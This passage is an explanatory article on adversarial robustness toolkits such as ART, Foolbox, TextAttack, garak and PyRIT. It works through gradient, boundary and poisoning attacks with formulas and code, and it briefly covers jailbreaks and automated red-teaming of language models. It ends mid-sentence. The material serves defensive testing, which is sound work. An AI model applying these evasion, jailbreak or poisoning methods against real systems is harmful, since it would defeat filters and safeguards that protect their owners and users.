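# Open-source adversarial robustness toolkits: what they contain and how they keep up with new attacks

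## Attacks on machine-learning models and the libraries that collect them

An adversarial robustness toolkit is a software library with which developers attack their own machine-learning model, add countermeasures and measure how much the countermeasures help. A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules, and it can fail in ways that its builders would not guess: a few stickers on a stop sign, or one synonym in a film review, can turn a correct answer into a confident wrong one. Researchers keep publishing new ways to provoke such failures. A toolkit collects them, so that somebody who did not invent an attack can run it on a model that the inventor never saw. (Code that researchers release with a single paper, to back up that paper's results, is not a toolkit in this sense, though much of what toolkits contain started out that way.)

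One of the broadest toolkits is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a Python library that IBM started and later donated to the Linux Foundation.

### Four kinds of attack

In announcing version 1.4 of the library, IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* sorts the threats into evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference.

An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model so that the model gives a wrong or forbidden output. *Machine Learning in Python* (Raschka, Patterson and Nolet, 2020) describes a 2018 experiment by Eykholt and colleagues in which small stickers on stop signs caused misclassification 100% of the time in the laboratory and 85% of the time in a field test with video from a moving vehicle. An attack is untargeted if any wrong answer will do, and targeted if the attacker picks the answer, such as making the model read a stop sign as a speed limit. A jailbreak,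 a prompt that gets a language model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse, also counts as evasion, although there is often no harmless original input to compare it with.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker instead changes the training data, either to make the model worse in general or to plant a hidden trigger in it. This is a realistic threat because developers often train on data that outsiders wrote. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) lists social media and crowdsourcing among the common sources. For example, if a spam filter retrains every night on the messages its users mark as "not spam", a spammer with enough accounts can train it to let his own mail through.

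Extraction means copying a model's behaviour by querying it. If a company sells credit scores through a web service, a rival could submit thousands of invented applicants, record the score for each, and train its own model on the pairs.

Inference attacks extract facts about the training data. The simplest version tests whether a given person's record was in the data. If a hospital trained the model on patients with one particular disease, learning that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. IBM Research describes two other versions. Attribute inference recovers a missing value, such as someone's exact age or salary, from the model and a few other facts about that person. Model inversion reconstructs typical training examples, and in IBM's demonstration it recovers a recognisable image for each of the ten handwritten digits.

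The four types of attack overlap. An attacker who wants to evade a classifier but cannot see inside it may first train an imitation on the classifier's answers, which is very like extraction, and then attack the imitation. The list is not standard either. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the keywords evasion, data poisoning, privacy breach and abuse.

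### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and its weights, the numbers that training has set. With these the attacker can compute gradients, and gradients make the search for a damaging change much easier. Write $L(x,y)$ for the model's loss, a number that grows as the model's answer on input $x$ moves away from the correct label $y$. For a small change $\delta$, as Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Foolbox*, put it,

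$$L(x+\delta,\,y)\;\approx\;L(x,y)+\delta^{\top}\nabla_x L(x,y).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which a small change to the pixels increases the model's loss the most. The attacker takes a step in that direction, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. Corona, Biggio and Maiorca (2016) demonstrate a similar procedure in *AdversariaLib*. They trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, then altered an image of a 3 step by step, following the gradient of the classifier's score downward, until the classifier labeled it a 7, even though it looked nothing like a 7 to a human eye.

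Keeping a model's weights secret protects it less than one might hope. A black-box attacker has only the model's outputs, and the difficulty of the attack depends on what those outputs include. Some services return a probability for every class, so an attacker can change the input slightly, watch the probabilities move, and estimate the gradient. Others return only the winning class, but some attacks still work. One is the Boundary Attack, which its inventors, Rauber and colleagues, call as effective as the best gradient-based attacks at finding small changes. An attacker can also use a surrogate model, the imitation already mentioned, because changes that fool one model often fool another that does the same task. Corona and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that a surrogate trained on a fairly small data set can be enough to evade the real target with high probability.

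Between the two lie the grey-box cases, where the attacker knows, for instance, the architecture or the training data but not the weights.

### Perturbation budgets and norms

With no limit on the change, evasion is trivial: replace the picture of a 3 with a picture of a 7. An evasion test therefore needs a perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$ (epsilon), which is the largest change the attacker may make. If $C(x)$ is the class that the model assigns to $x$, an untargeted attack looks for a $\delta$ such that

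$$C(x+\delta)\neq C(x)\quad\text{and}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\epsilon .$$

The double bars stand for a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. Four are in common use, and they disagree about what "small" means. Take a grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with black as 0 and white as 1, and compare two changes to it:

| Norm | What it measures | All 784 pixels brighter by 0.1 | One pixel from black to white |
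|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$ | number of pixels changed | 784 | 1 |
| $\ell_1$ | sum of the absolute changes | 78.4 | 1 |
| $\ell_2$ | square root of the sum of squared changes | 2.8 | 1 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | largest change to any one pixel | 0.1 | 1 |

An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1 permits the faint overall brightening but not the single white dot, whereas an $\ell_2$ budget of 1 permits only the dot. Readers therefore can't interpret a claim that a model withstands attacks "at epsilon 0.3" unless they know the norm and the pixel scale, since 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 is about 77 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

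Norms don't carry over neatly to text, because a word can't be changed by a small numerical amount the way a pixel's brightness can. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020) gives the example of a review that praises a "perfect performance by the actor". A sentiment classifier rated it positive with 99% confidence, but negative with 100% confidence after an attack replaced "perfect" with "spotless". Instead of a norm, text attacks use constraints to limit changes, such as requiring the new word to be close in meaning or the same part of speech, or requiring the whole sentence to stay similar according to a second model. These constraints are less precise than a norm because they depend on other software that makes mistakes.

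### Robust accuracy

Ordinary accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the attacks tried. For $n$ test inputs $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$,

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\,C(x_i+\delta)=y_i\ \text{for every}\ \delta\ \text{tried within}\ \epsilon\,\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not, and where $\delta=0$ (no attack) is always among the changes tried.

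Adding another attack can lower a model's measured robust accuracy but never raise it, so the measurement is an upper bound on the model's accuracy under the best possible attack. An experiment by Morris and colleagues, who ran five published attacks on one small sentiment classifier, shows how loose this bound can be. The classifier got 77.3% of the test sentences right without an attack, 64.6% under HotFlip and 2.2% under TextFooler. Part of the gap between the two attacks arises because the HotFlip recipe limits how many words the attack may change and the TextFooler recipe does not, but somebody who had run only HotFlip would still have greatly overestimated the classifier's robustness.

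Instead of fixing a budget and counting the inputs that survive, one can find the smallest change that fools the model on each input and average the sizes, which Rauber and colleagues prefer. This measure can also overstate robustness, because practical attacks almost never find the true minimum and the average comes out too large. Their remedy is to run as many attacks as possible and keep the smallest change found for each input.

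### Why researchers built libraries

That remedy takes a lot of work if the code for each attack is in a different place. In 2017, according to Rauber and colleagues, the code for most known attacks was either unavailable or tied to one deep-learning framework (the software, such as TensorFlow or PyTorch, in which developers build and train neural networks), and two implementations of the same attack often differed in their details. As Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) explain in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, this makes published results hard to interpret, because high accuracy under attack could mean either that the model is robust or that the researchers implemented a weak version of the attack.

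Shared code removes much of that ambiguity. A common implementation makes two scores comparable, but it cannot show that the library's attacks are the right ones for a given model. A defence that happens to block all of them will score well even if other attacks defeat it. Papernot and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they promise that, with their library, high accuracy on a benchmark corresponds to a robust model.

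CleverHans dates from 2016 and began as a collection of attacks on image classifiers written in TensorFlow. AdversariaLib, from the University of Cagliari, may be older. Corona and colleagues call it the first open-source library for testing the security of machine learning, but their description also dates from 2016 and does not give a date for the software, so the claim is hard to check. AdversariaLib contained one attack, the gradient method from the example of the 3 and the 7. Foolbox followed from Tübingen in 2017, with more than 15 attacks and support for six frameworks.

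IBM's ART widened the scope in 2018. Nicolae and colleagues cover decision trees and other older kinds of model as well as neural networks, and they supply countermeasures and a filter for poisoned data alongside the attacks. Version 1.4, released about a year after version 1.0, was the first to handle all four kinds of attack. By then there were enough libraries to bring back a little of the problem they were meant to solve. Raschka and colleagues compare five of them and list more than 30 evasion attacks, but only four of those attacks appear in all five libraries.

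Attacks on text later went through the same cycle. In 2020, Morris and colleagues complained that every attack had its own code repository and was tested on its own data, and that small details missing from the papers made replication unreliable. They responded with TextAttack, which rebuilt 16 published attacks from shared parts. The same complaint returned with chatbots. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) observe in *garak* that professional testers had ART for image systems but, for language models, had to rely on whatever code researchers chose to publish, much of which needed heavy changes before it would run on anything else. Their tool, also called garak, sends a language model large numbers of hostile prompts and checks the replies.

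Microsoft (2024) released PyRIT in February 2024. It grew out of one-off scripts that the company's testers wrote for their work. Promptfoo, another open-source tool for testing applications built on language models, comes from a company founded in 2024. Webster and D'Angelo say in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that it has more than 350,000 developers as users, by their own count. OpenAI (2026) announced in March 2026 that it was buying the company and would continue the open-source project.

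### Who uses a toolkit, and for what

Researchers use toolkits to test whether a new attack beats older ones on the same model and data, and to give a new defence a score that others can check. Papernot and colleagues ask users to report the library's version and every attack setting, because a bug fix can change a published score.

A developer with one model to release by a set date needs to know whether it is ready and, if not, whether anything in the toolkit can help. IBM Research gives the example of a company that uses inference attacks to check how much a model leaks about the people in its training data, retrains it with a privacy safeguard, and repeats the attacks before deployment.

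For security teams, including the "red teams" that attack a system on behalf of its owner, a single successful attack counts as a finding, but they also need a record that will convince the people who must fix the problem. PyRIT therefore stores every exchange with the model under test. The paper *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) describes testers sharing those records with stakeholders during and after an operation; Microsoft's red team had used the tool in more than 100 operations by then. Automation also helps testers repeat a prompt many times, which is useful because a language model may refuse a request nine times and comply the tenth. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by the same team, credits automated testing with letting them estimate how often a given failure happens, which would be very hard to do by typing prompts by hand.

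All these users depend on a toolkit keeping up with new attacks and with changes in the machine-learning frameworks it runs on, neither of which its maintainers control. Robust accuracy measured against old attacks remains an upper bound, but it can become too high to be useful as new attacks appear. The frameworks change too. CleverHans began in TensorFlow, but by 2020 Raschka and colleagues were reporting that many researchers had abandoned TensorFlow for PyTorch, and ART 1.0 already needed separate connecting code for TensorFlow 1 and TensorFlow 2.

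## How a toolkit connects to a model

A toolkit's attacks connect to the developer's model through a wrapper, which is code that gives the toolkit a uniform way to query the model and, where possible, compute its gradients. ART calls its wrappers estimators. Most mistakes developers make with a toolkit involve the wrapper, and many of them produce a wrong score without an error message.

### What the developer supplies and what comes back

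According to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation, the wrapper for PyTorch models, `PyTorchClassifier`, needs the trained model, its loss function, the shape of one input and the number of classes. The optional arguments `clip_values` and `preprocessing` are almost as important. `clip_values` sets the lowest and highest values an input may contain. `preprocessing` holds two numbers. The wrapper subtracts the first from every input and divides the result by the second before passing it to the model.

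The example below wraps a handwritten-digit classifier and attacks it. The test images are in an array from NumPy, Python's usual library for numerical arrays, and their pixel values range from 0 to 1.

```python
import numpy as np
import torch
from art.attacks.evasion import FastGradientMethod
from art.estimators.classification import PyTorchClassifier

data = np.load("digits_test.npz")
x_test, y_test = data["x"], data["y"]      # x_test: (n, 1, 28, 28), float32
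model = torch.load("digits.pt", weights_only=False)

classifier = PyTorchClassifier(
    model=model,
    loss=torch.nn.CrossEntropyLoss(),
    input_shape=(1, 28, 28),
    nb_classes=10,
    clip_values=(0.0, 1.0),
    preprocessing=(0.1307, 0.3081),        # mean, standard deviation
)

attack = FastGradientMethod(estimator=classifier, eps=0.1)
x_adv = attack.generate(x=x_test)

clean = classifier.predict(x_test).argmax(axis=1) == y_test
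attacked = classifier.predict(x_adv).argmax(axis=1) == y_test
print("robust accuracy:", (clean & attacked).mean())
```

When `generate` runs, the attack calls the wrapper's `loss_gradient` function. The wrapper converts the images from NumPy to PyTorch's format, moves them to the graphics processor (GPU) if there is one, applies the preprocessing, runs the model, and computes the loss and its gradient with respect to the pixels. It returns the gradient as a NumPy array, which the attack uses to change the images. Nothing in this attack's code refers to PyTorch, so the developer could swap in a TensorFlow model by changing only the wrapper.

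The last line counts an image only if the model classifies it correctly both before and after the attack. The check before the attack is needed because the example gives the attack no labels, so ART uses the model's own predictions instead. (ART's documentation recommends this to avoid "label leaking", where the change to an image reveals its correct label.) If the model's original prediction was wrong, the attack tries to change that prediction and may make it correct, which shouldn't count as robustness.

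Besides `loss_gradient`, the wrapper offers `predict`, which returns one score per class for each image, and `fit`, which trains the model, as some countermeasures require. `class_gradient` returns the effect of each pixel on each class's score. For this classifier, that is 7,840 numbers per image, ten times as many as in the loss gradient.

### Which attacks can run on which models

Not every model can supply all of this, so the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) builds its wrappers from smaller classes, listed in its *art.estimators* reference. `BaseEstimator` covers prediction and training, `LossGradientsMixin` adds loss gradients, and others add access to a neural network's inner layers or to the structure of a decision tree.

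Each attack declares which classes it requires. For example, one attack in HEART, a library built on ART, requires `(BaseEstimator, LossGradientsMixin)`. ART raises an error if the developer's wrapper lacks a required class, which is better than continuing silently. An old version of Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks* documentation notes that the gradient sign attack "does not do anything" for certain models, so a test script that didn't check for this could have counted every image as having withstood the attack.

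The table gives the requirements of some of ART's evasion attacks, mostly from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.evasion* reference.

| Attack | What it needs from the wrapper | Neural network with known weights | Decision tree | Remote service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | predicted class | yes | yes | yes |
| ZOO | score for each class | yes | yes | only if the service returns scores |
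| Fast gradient method, Auto-PGD | loss gradient | yes | no | no |
| DeepFool, Carlini and Wagner | loss and class gradients | yes | no | no |
| Feature Adversaries | outputs of an inner layer | yes | no | no |
| Decision Tree Attack | the tree itself | no | yes | no |

A gradient attack fails on a decision tree because the tree's gradient is zero almost everywhere, which gives the attack no direction in which to change the input. The tree compares features with thresholds ("is the income below 30,000?") and gives every input that ends in the same leaf the same answer, so its output is flat except for sudden jumps at the thresholds.

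An attacker who has the decision tree itself doesn't need gradients. The notebook *ART decision tree classifier attack* describes a method that starts at the leaf the input reaches, goes up one node, searches the other branch for a leaf with a different class, and changes only the features that keep the input from reaching that leaf. If a tree rejects loan applications with incomes below 30,000, an applicant with an income of 29,500 needs to report just over 30,000. By default, ART overshoots the threshold by 0.001.

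The owner of a remote service doesn't share its model's gradients. For this case, ART provides `BlackBoxClassifier`, which takes a prediction function instead of a model. The developer writes this function to send inputs to the service and return the predicted classes. The wrapper has no gradient functions, and calling `fit` raises an error.

The Boundary Attack works with this wrapper, but it can take many queries. ART's default settings allow 5,000 iterations, 25 trials per iteration and 20 samples per trial, or 2.5 million queries for a single image in a bad case. ZOO estimates gradients from small differences in the model's scores. In the notebook *classifier scikitlearn BaggingClassifier.ipynb*, ART's developers run it on an ensemble of ten models from scikit-learn, a library of mostly older methods. These models are decision trees by default, so ZOO does run on trees, but it probably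 struggles with them because a small change to the input that crosses no threshold doesn't change any score.

ART can also imitate a black-box attacker. Nicolae and colleagues describe a second wrapper, placed around the first, that replaces the true gradient with an estimate made from repeated predictions, so that ordinary gradient attacks can use it. This only imitates black-box access, because the documented input is a classifier that already has gradients. A developer can use the wrapper to find out how much harder their own model is to attack without the weights, but it is not designed for use on somebody else's service.

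An attack may need more from a model than its declared classifier type suggests. ART's version of AutoAttack lists any classifier as acceptable, but four of the five attacks it runs by default need gradients. A developer with a black-box model would have to supply a different list of attacks.

### Two ways to support several frameworks

ART's design suits nearly every Python framework, including those for decision trees, because they can exchange NumPy arrays. To support a new framework, the maintainers write one wrapper, and every attack that needs only what this wrapper offers can run on it.

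Using NumPy slows attacks down. NumPy works in the computer's main memory, while large neural networks usually run on a GPU with its own memory, so each step of an attack copies the images to the GPU and the gradients back. For a batch of 32 colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, that is about 19 megabytes in each direction, or nearly 4 gigabytes in total over an attack of 100 steps. The attack's own arithmetic also runs on the slower main processor.

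To avoid this, ART's maintainers have rewritten some attacks for particular frameworks. The adversarial patch, a printable sticker that disrupts a classifier, exists in NumPy, PyTorch and TensorFlow 2 versions. These use the framework's own arrays, which the PyTorch wrapper's gradient function now accepts too. But someone has to maintain all three versions, and they have diverged. Only the PyTorch version lets the user choose between a round and a square patch, and the NumPy version supports only targeted attacks. The difference is larger for Feature Adversaries, an attack that makes one image resemble another in a network's inner layers. The NumPy version uses an optimisation method called L-BFGS-B, while the PyTorch version uses projected gradient descent by default. Two developers who run the ART attack of the same name on the same model could therefore get different scores.

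Foolbox also used to go through NumPy. For version 3, its developers rewrote the whole library on top of EagerPy, a translation layer described by Rauber, Bethge and Brendel (2020). An EagerPy tensor wraps an array from PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX or NumPy. If an attack computes `x.square().sum().sqrt()`, EagerPy passes each operation to the array's own framework, and the data stays on the GPU.

Gradients were the hardest part to unify. In PyTorch, the programmer marks an array, runs the computation, calls `backward()` and reads the gradient from the array. In TensorFlow, the programmer records the computation on a "tape", then uses the tape to compute the gradient. JAX instead takes a function and returns another function that computes its gradient. EagerPy uses JAX's approach for all three, so an attack's author writes the loss as a function and gets its value and gradient in one call.

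Rauber and colleagues claim that this adds virtually no overhead. They give no timings, but the claim is plausible for large models, where passing on a function call takes far less time than running the network.

With EagerPy, Foolbox also needs only one version of each attack instead of three. The maintenance work moves to the translation layer, where every operation needs an equivalent in every framework and a change in any framework can break all the attacks at once. A large test suite checks that the frameworks give consistent results, and the developers merge new code only if it passes. The design is also narrower than ART's, because EagerPy covers only frameworks that execute each operation immediately, which excludes TensorFlow 1, and has no gradients for NumPy. ART's slower method is more useful for a company whose fraud model is a set of decision trees. Someone who runs thousands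 of gradient attacks on PyTorch image classifiers has good reason to prefer Foolbox.

### Wrapper mistakes and the false results they produce

An attack's settings need to match the model's input range. If the digit images hold values from 0 to 255 and the developer leaves epsilon at 0.3, ART's default for the fast gradient method, the attack can change each pixel by less than a third of one brightness step. The attack fails on almost every image, which makes the model look robust.

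An error in `clip_values` can have the opposite effect. If the pixels run to 255 but the developer declares a range of 0 to 1, clipping sets every pixel above 1 to 1 and leaves an almost black image. The model fails on it, and the test records a successful attack that went far over its budget. This can happen because clipping is the last step in the formula that Nicolae and colleagues give. Enforcing the budget again after clipping would prevent it. Developers can quickly check for this by computing `np.abs(x_adv - x_test).max()`, which should not exceed epsilon for an attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget.

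Some range errors stop the program, which wastes time but doesn't produce a misleading robustness score. ART lets developers declare a separate range for each feature, but a user reported on GitHub that the Brendel and Bethge attack crashed on such ranges because its compiled code accepts only single numbers.

**Preprocessing outside the wrapper.** Many developers standardise their images when they load them, then pass the standardised images to the attack. The predictions are correct, so the error is easy to miss, but epsilon now applies to standardised values. In the example above, where the standard deviation is 0.3081, a budget of 0.1 becomes 0.031 on the original pixel scale, so the developer reports robustness at 0.1 after testing less than a third of that.

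Leaving a preprocessing step out of the wrapper can make a system look less robust than it is. If the real system compresses each image before classifying it but the wrapper doesn't, the attack may find tiny changes that compression would have erased. ART's wrappers accept preprocessing steps through a separate argument and differentiate through them, or approximate the gradient where a step has none.

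**Probabilities in place of logits.** A neural classifier first computes logits, one unbounded score $Z_i$ per class, and a function called softmax then turns them into probabilities $F_i$ that sum to 1. ART's documentation advises developers to supply logits where possible, to keep attacks efficient. The reason is easiest to see with two classes, $y$ and $j$, where

$$\nabla_x F_y = F_y\,(1-F_y)\,\nabla_x (Z_y - Z_j).$$

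If the model assigns class $y$ a probability of 0.999999, the factor in front is about one millionth, so the gradient of the probability nearly vanishes even though the logits still give a clear direction. An attack that depends on the gradient's size, such as Carlini and Wagner's, can stall, which makes the model look more robust than it is. Attacks that use only the gradient's sign are less affected until the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

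Carlini and Wagner's attack also has a confidence setting, the margin by which the new class must beat all others. Logits can easily differ by 5, but probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so an attack with the confidence set to 5 will fail on every image if the model outputs probabilities, however fragile the model is. ART's Keras wrapper has a `use_logits` argument for declaring the output type. The PyTorch wrapper doesn't, so the developer has to check the model's last layer.

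Leaving a model in training mode can distort its robustness score, because two common kinds of layer behave differently during training. Dropout switches off random neurons, and batch normalisation rescales each image using statistics from the whole batch. The resulting random mistakes can be counted as successful attacks, which makes the model look less robust, while noisy gradients can weaken the real attack, which makes it look more robust. In PyTorch, batch normalisation in training mode also updates its stored averages with every prediction, so the model changes during the test.

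ART's gradient functions switch the model to evaluation mode by default. Recurrent networks, which process sequences, are an exception because NVIDIA's GPU library cannot differentiate them in evaluation mode. The PyTorch wrapper therefore keeps them in training mode and freezes the dropout and batch normalisation layers. `BlackBoxClassifier` only calls the function that the developer wrote, so it does not set the mode or freeze any layers.

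Running an attack with two extreme budgets exposes several of these mistakes. ART's maintainers changed projected gradient descent to accept an epsilon of zero so that users could check their setups, according to Safety CLI's copy of the changelog. At zero, accuracy should match what the developer measured without the toolkit. If it doesn't, the preprocessing or the training mode is probably the cause. At the other extreme, an $\ell_\infty$ budget as wide as the whole pixel range lets the attack replace the image with any other. If the model still classifies many images correctly, the attack isn't getting useful gradients.

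## How attacks are implemented and packaged

Once a wrapper returns a correct gradient, the attack code can be very short. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which ART packages as `FastGradientMethod`, computes one gradient and moves every feature of the input by the same amount.

### One step along the gradient

Let $g=\nabla_x L(x,y)$ be the gradient of the model's loss at the original input. A small change $\delta$ raises the loss by about $\delta^{\top}g=\sum_i \delta_i g_i$. An $\ell_\infty$ budget limits each feature separately, so the attacker can maximise this sum one term at a time, choosing $\delta_i=+\epsilon$ where $g_i$ is positive and $\delta_i=-\epsilon$ where it is negative. With clipping to the valid input range, this gives

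$$x_{\text{adv}}=\operatorname{clip}\big(x+\epsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y)),\;x_{\min},\,x_{\max}\big).$$

For example, suppose a spam filter looks at three features of a message, each on a scale from 0 to 1: how many links it has, how much it resembles the recipient's earlier mail, and how much of it is in capital letters. The filter is a logistic classifier with weights $(2,-1,3)$ and bias $-0.8$, so its score is

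$$z=2x_1-x_2+3x_3-0.8,$$

and it labels a message as spam if $z$ is above 0. A message with features $(0.5, 0.4, 0.2)$ scores 0.4, which the logistic function turns into a 60% probability of spam.

With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient of a logistic classifier is $(p-y)\,w$, where $p$ is the predicted probability, $y$ is the correct label (1 for spam) and $w$ is the list of weights. Here the gradient is $-0.40\cdot(2,-1,3)=(-0.80,\,0.40,\,-1.20)$. Following its signs, the spammer uses fewer links, imitates the recipient's earlier mail more closely and uses fewer capitals. With a budget of 0.1, the message moves to $(0.4, 0.5, 0.1)$. The score falls to $-0.2$ and the probability to 45%, so the filter lets the message through.

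The score fell by 0.6, which is the budget times the sum of the absolute weights, $0.1\times(2+1+3)$. A budget of just over $0.4/6\approx0.067$ would have been enough. The same formula helps explain why images are so easy to attack. For a linear classifier with 784 input pixels and an average absolute weight of 0.1, changing each pixel by 0.05 can move the score by 3.9, which is enough to turn 95% confidence in the right answer into 73% confidence in the wrong one.

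The best step is different for other norms. In place of the sign, Nicolae and colleagues use $g/\lVert g\rVert_p$ for $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ budgets in version 1.0 of ART. This is the best possible direction for $\ell_2$ but not for $\ell_1$, where the attacker gains most by spending the whole budget on the feature with the largest gradient. With an $\ell_1$ budget of 0.15, their formula lowers the example's score only to 0.05, so the filter still catches the message. Spending all 0.15 on capital letters lowers it to $-0.05$. (The formula as printed also lacks the minus sign that a targeted attack needs, so a programmer who copied it would push the input away from the target class.)

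A targeted attack replaces $y$ with the class the attacker wants and subtracts the step instead of adding it. In ART, the user sets `targeted=True` and passes the target classes to `generate`. The `minimal` option starts with a budget of one `eps_step` and increases it by the same amount until the attack succeeds or the budget reaches the maximum. With steps of 0.02, it would fail on the spam example at 0.06 and succeed at 0.08.

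According to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation, `eps` can also be an array with a different budget for each feature, and a mask can keep some features unchanged. This is useful for tabular data, where an attacker may control only some columns. If the spammer can't change the capitals, a budget of 0.1 lowers the score by only 0.3, and the filter still catches the message.

### Many small steps

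The approximation behind FGSM is exact for a linear score but can fail for a neural network, whose gradient changes as the input changes. Suppose a model has one feature and the score $z(x)=10(x-0.3)^2-0.05$, where a positive score is correct. At $x=0.4$ the score is 0.05 and the gradient is positive, so the attacker lowers $x$. With a budget of 0.2, FGSM moves to $x=0.2$, where the score is again 0.05, and skips the region in between where the model is wrong. A first step of 0.05 would have reached $x=0.35$, where the score is $-0.025$.

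Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many such steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ is the projection, which brings the input back inside the budget if a step leaves it. For $\ell_\infty$, the projection limits each feature to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. For $\ell_2$, it shrinks the whole change to length $\epsilon$. The code then clips the input to the valid range, as before.

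The attack can start from the original input or from a random point within the budget. A random start helps because the gradient at the original input may be zero, or following it may lead to a point where the loss stops rising while the model still answers correctly. The attack can also be run from several starts, and it succeeds if any of them does.

Toolkits use different names for these settings. The table compares ART with Torchattacks, a library of attacks for PyTorch, and an older TensorFlow version of CleverHans.

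| Setting | ART | Torchattacks | CleverHans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | `eps` | `eps` | `eps` |
| Step size | `eps_step` | `alpha` | `eps_iter` |
| Number of steps | `max_iter` | `steps` | `nb_iter` |
| Random start | `num_random_init` above 0 | `random_start` | `rand_init` |
| Restarts | `num_random_init` above 1 | none | none |
| Target | `targeted`, with labels in `y` | a separate call | `y_target` |
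| Valid input range | set in the wrapper | always 0 to 1 | `clip_min`, `clip_max` |

The step size and the number of steps have to fit the budget. By default, Torchattacks uses a budget of 8/255, a step size of 2/255 and 10 steps. Each pixel can move by up to 20/255, which is enough to cross the whole permitted range of 16/255. The usage example in the library's source code halves the step size but keeps 10 steps, so a pixel can move by at most 10/255 and can't reach the far edge if it starts near the opposite one. If the steps are very large, the projection sends the input back to the edge each time, and the attack jumps between extremes, skipping the values in between. Auto-PGD, a later version, adjusts the step size during the run.

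PGD requires far more computation than FGSM. On 10,000 images, PGD with 100 steps and five starts computes 5 million gradients, compared with 10,000 for FGSM. Nicolae and colleagues point out that FGSM is popular for generating training examples in bulk because it requires so little computation. PGD is the better choice for testing a finished model, unless it would take too long to run, because a model can withstand a single-step attack and still fail against a ten-step attack.

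### The smallest change that works

FGSM and PGD test whether an attack succeeds within a given perturbation budget, while DeepFool searches for the smallest change, measured in the $\ell_2$ norm, that alters the model's prediction.

For the spam filter, the calculation is exact. The boundary between spam and other mail is the flat surface where $z=0$, and the distance from the message to it is $|z|/\lVert w\rVert_2=0.4/\sqrt{14}\approx0.107$. The shortest way there is a step of

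$$-\frac{z}{\lVert w\rVert_2^2}\,w=-\frac{0.4}{14}(2,-1,3)\approx(-0.057,\;0.029,\;-0.086).$$

FGSM changes every feature by 0.1, which gives a total change with an $\ell_2$ length of 0.173, over 60% more. The length is greater because FGSM changes the second and third features equally, although the third affects the score three times as strongly.

A neural network has a boundary for every pair of classes, and the boundaries curve. DeepFool treats them as flat near the current input and estimates the distance to each. If $c$ is the model's original answer and $Z_k$ is the logit for class $k$, the nearest boundary belongs to the class

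$$l=\arg\min_{k\neq c}\frac{|Z_k(x)-Z_c(x)|}{\lVert\nabla Z_k(x)-\nabla Z_c(x)\rVert_2}.$$

The attack steps to that boundary, recomputes the distances from the new position, and repeats until the answer changes. ART allows 100 repetitions by default and then lengthens the total change very slightly, because an input exactly on the boundary may still get its old label. ART also considers only the 10 highest-scoring classes unless the user changes `nb_grads`. For a classifier with 1,000 classes, this avoids computing 990 gradients per step for classes that are unlikely to be the nearest.

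Carlini and Wagner's $\ell_2$ attack is slower but can aim at a chosen class. It searches for an input $x'$ that minimises

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2+c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq y}Z_i(x')-Z_y(x')+\kappa,\;0\Big),$$

where $y$ is now the target class and $\kappa$ is the confidence setting from the previous section. The first part penalises large changes. The second is zero once the target class leads all others by at least $\kappa$. If the constant $c$ is too small, the search saves on distance and never reaches the target, and if it is too large, the search reaches the target with a needlessly large change. ART therefore runs the whole search repeatedly and uses binary search to find a suitable $c$.

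ART's documentation recommends this attack as one of the main ones for testing a defence, but the default settings allow only 10 values of $c$ and 10 iterations for each. A developer should check whether raising these limits produces smaller changes to the input, which would mean the default run had not found the minimum.

In ART, the class name `CarliniLInfMethod` has referred to two different algorithms for the $\ell_\infty$ version of the attack. In version 1.0, the class took a fixed budget, `eps`, and searched for any successful input within it. Nicolae and colleagues state that this differed from the published attack. The class in the current documentation has no `eps` setting and looks for the smallest successful change by lowering a limit step by step. An old result from this class can't be compared with a new one unless both reports give the version of ART.

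A single run of a minimum-distance attack gives robust accuracy at every budget. If the model classifies an image correctly and the smallest change the attack finds that causes an error has a length of 0.8, the image counts as robust at a budget of 0.5 but not at 1.

### Attacks that see only the answer

The Boundary Attack needs only the predicted class, so it starts with an input that the model already gets wrong and moves it towards the original.

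Suppose the spammer learns only whether a message got through. The message $(0,1,0)$, with no links or capitals and a perfect imitation of earlier mail, gets through. The spammer then tries messages on the straight line between this one and the message he wants to send. The filter starts to block them at about $(0.41, 0.51, 0.16)$, a distance of 0.147 from the intended message. This is close to the minimum distance of 0.107, and the spammer has used no gradients or scores.

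To get closer to the original input, the Boundary Attack repeatedly takes a small random step sideways, which keeps the distance about the same, and then a small step towards the original. It keeps the new position only if the model still gives the wrong answer. The step sizes shrink when too many attempts fail and grow when most succeed, so the input gradually moves along the boundary towards the point nearest the original.

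HopSkipJump, which Nicolae and colleagues describe as an advanced version, replaces the random walk with an estimate of the gradient. It finds the boundary by binary search along a line, as the spammer did, and then tries many random points around that position. Points on the wrong-answer side count positively and points on the other side negatively:

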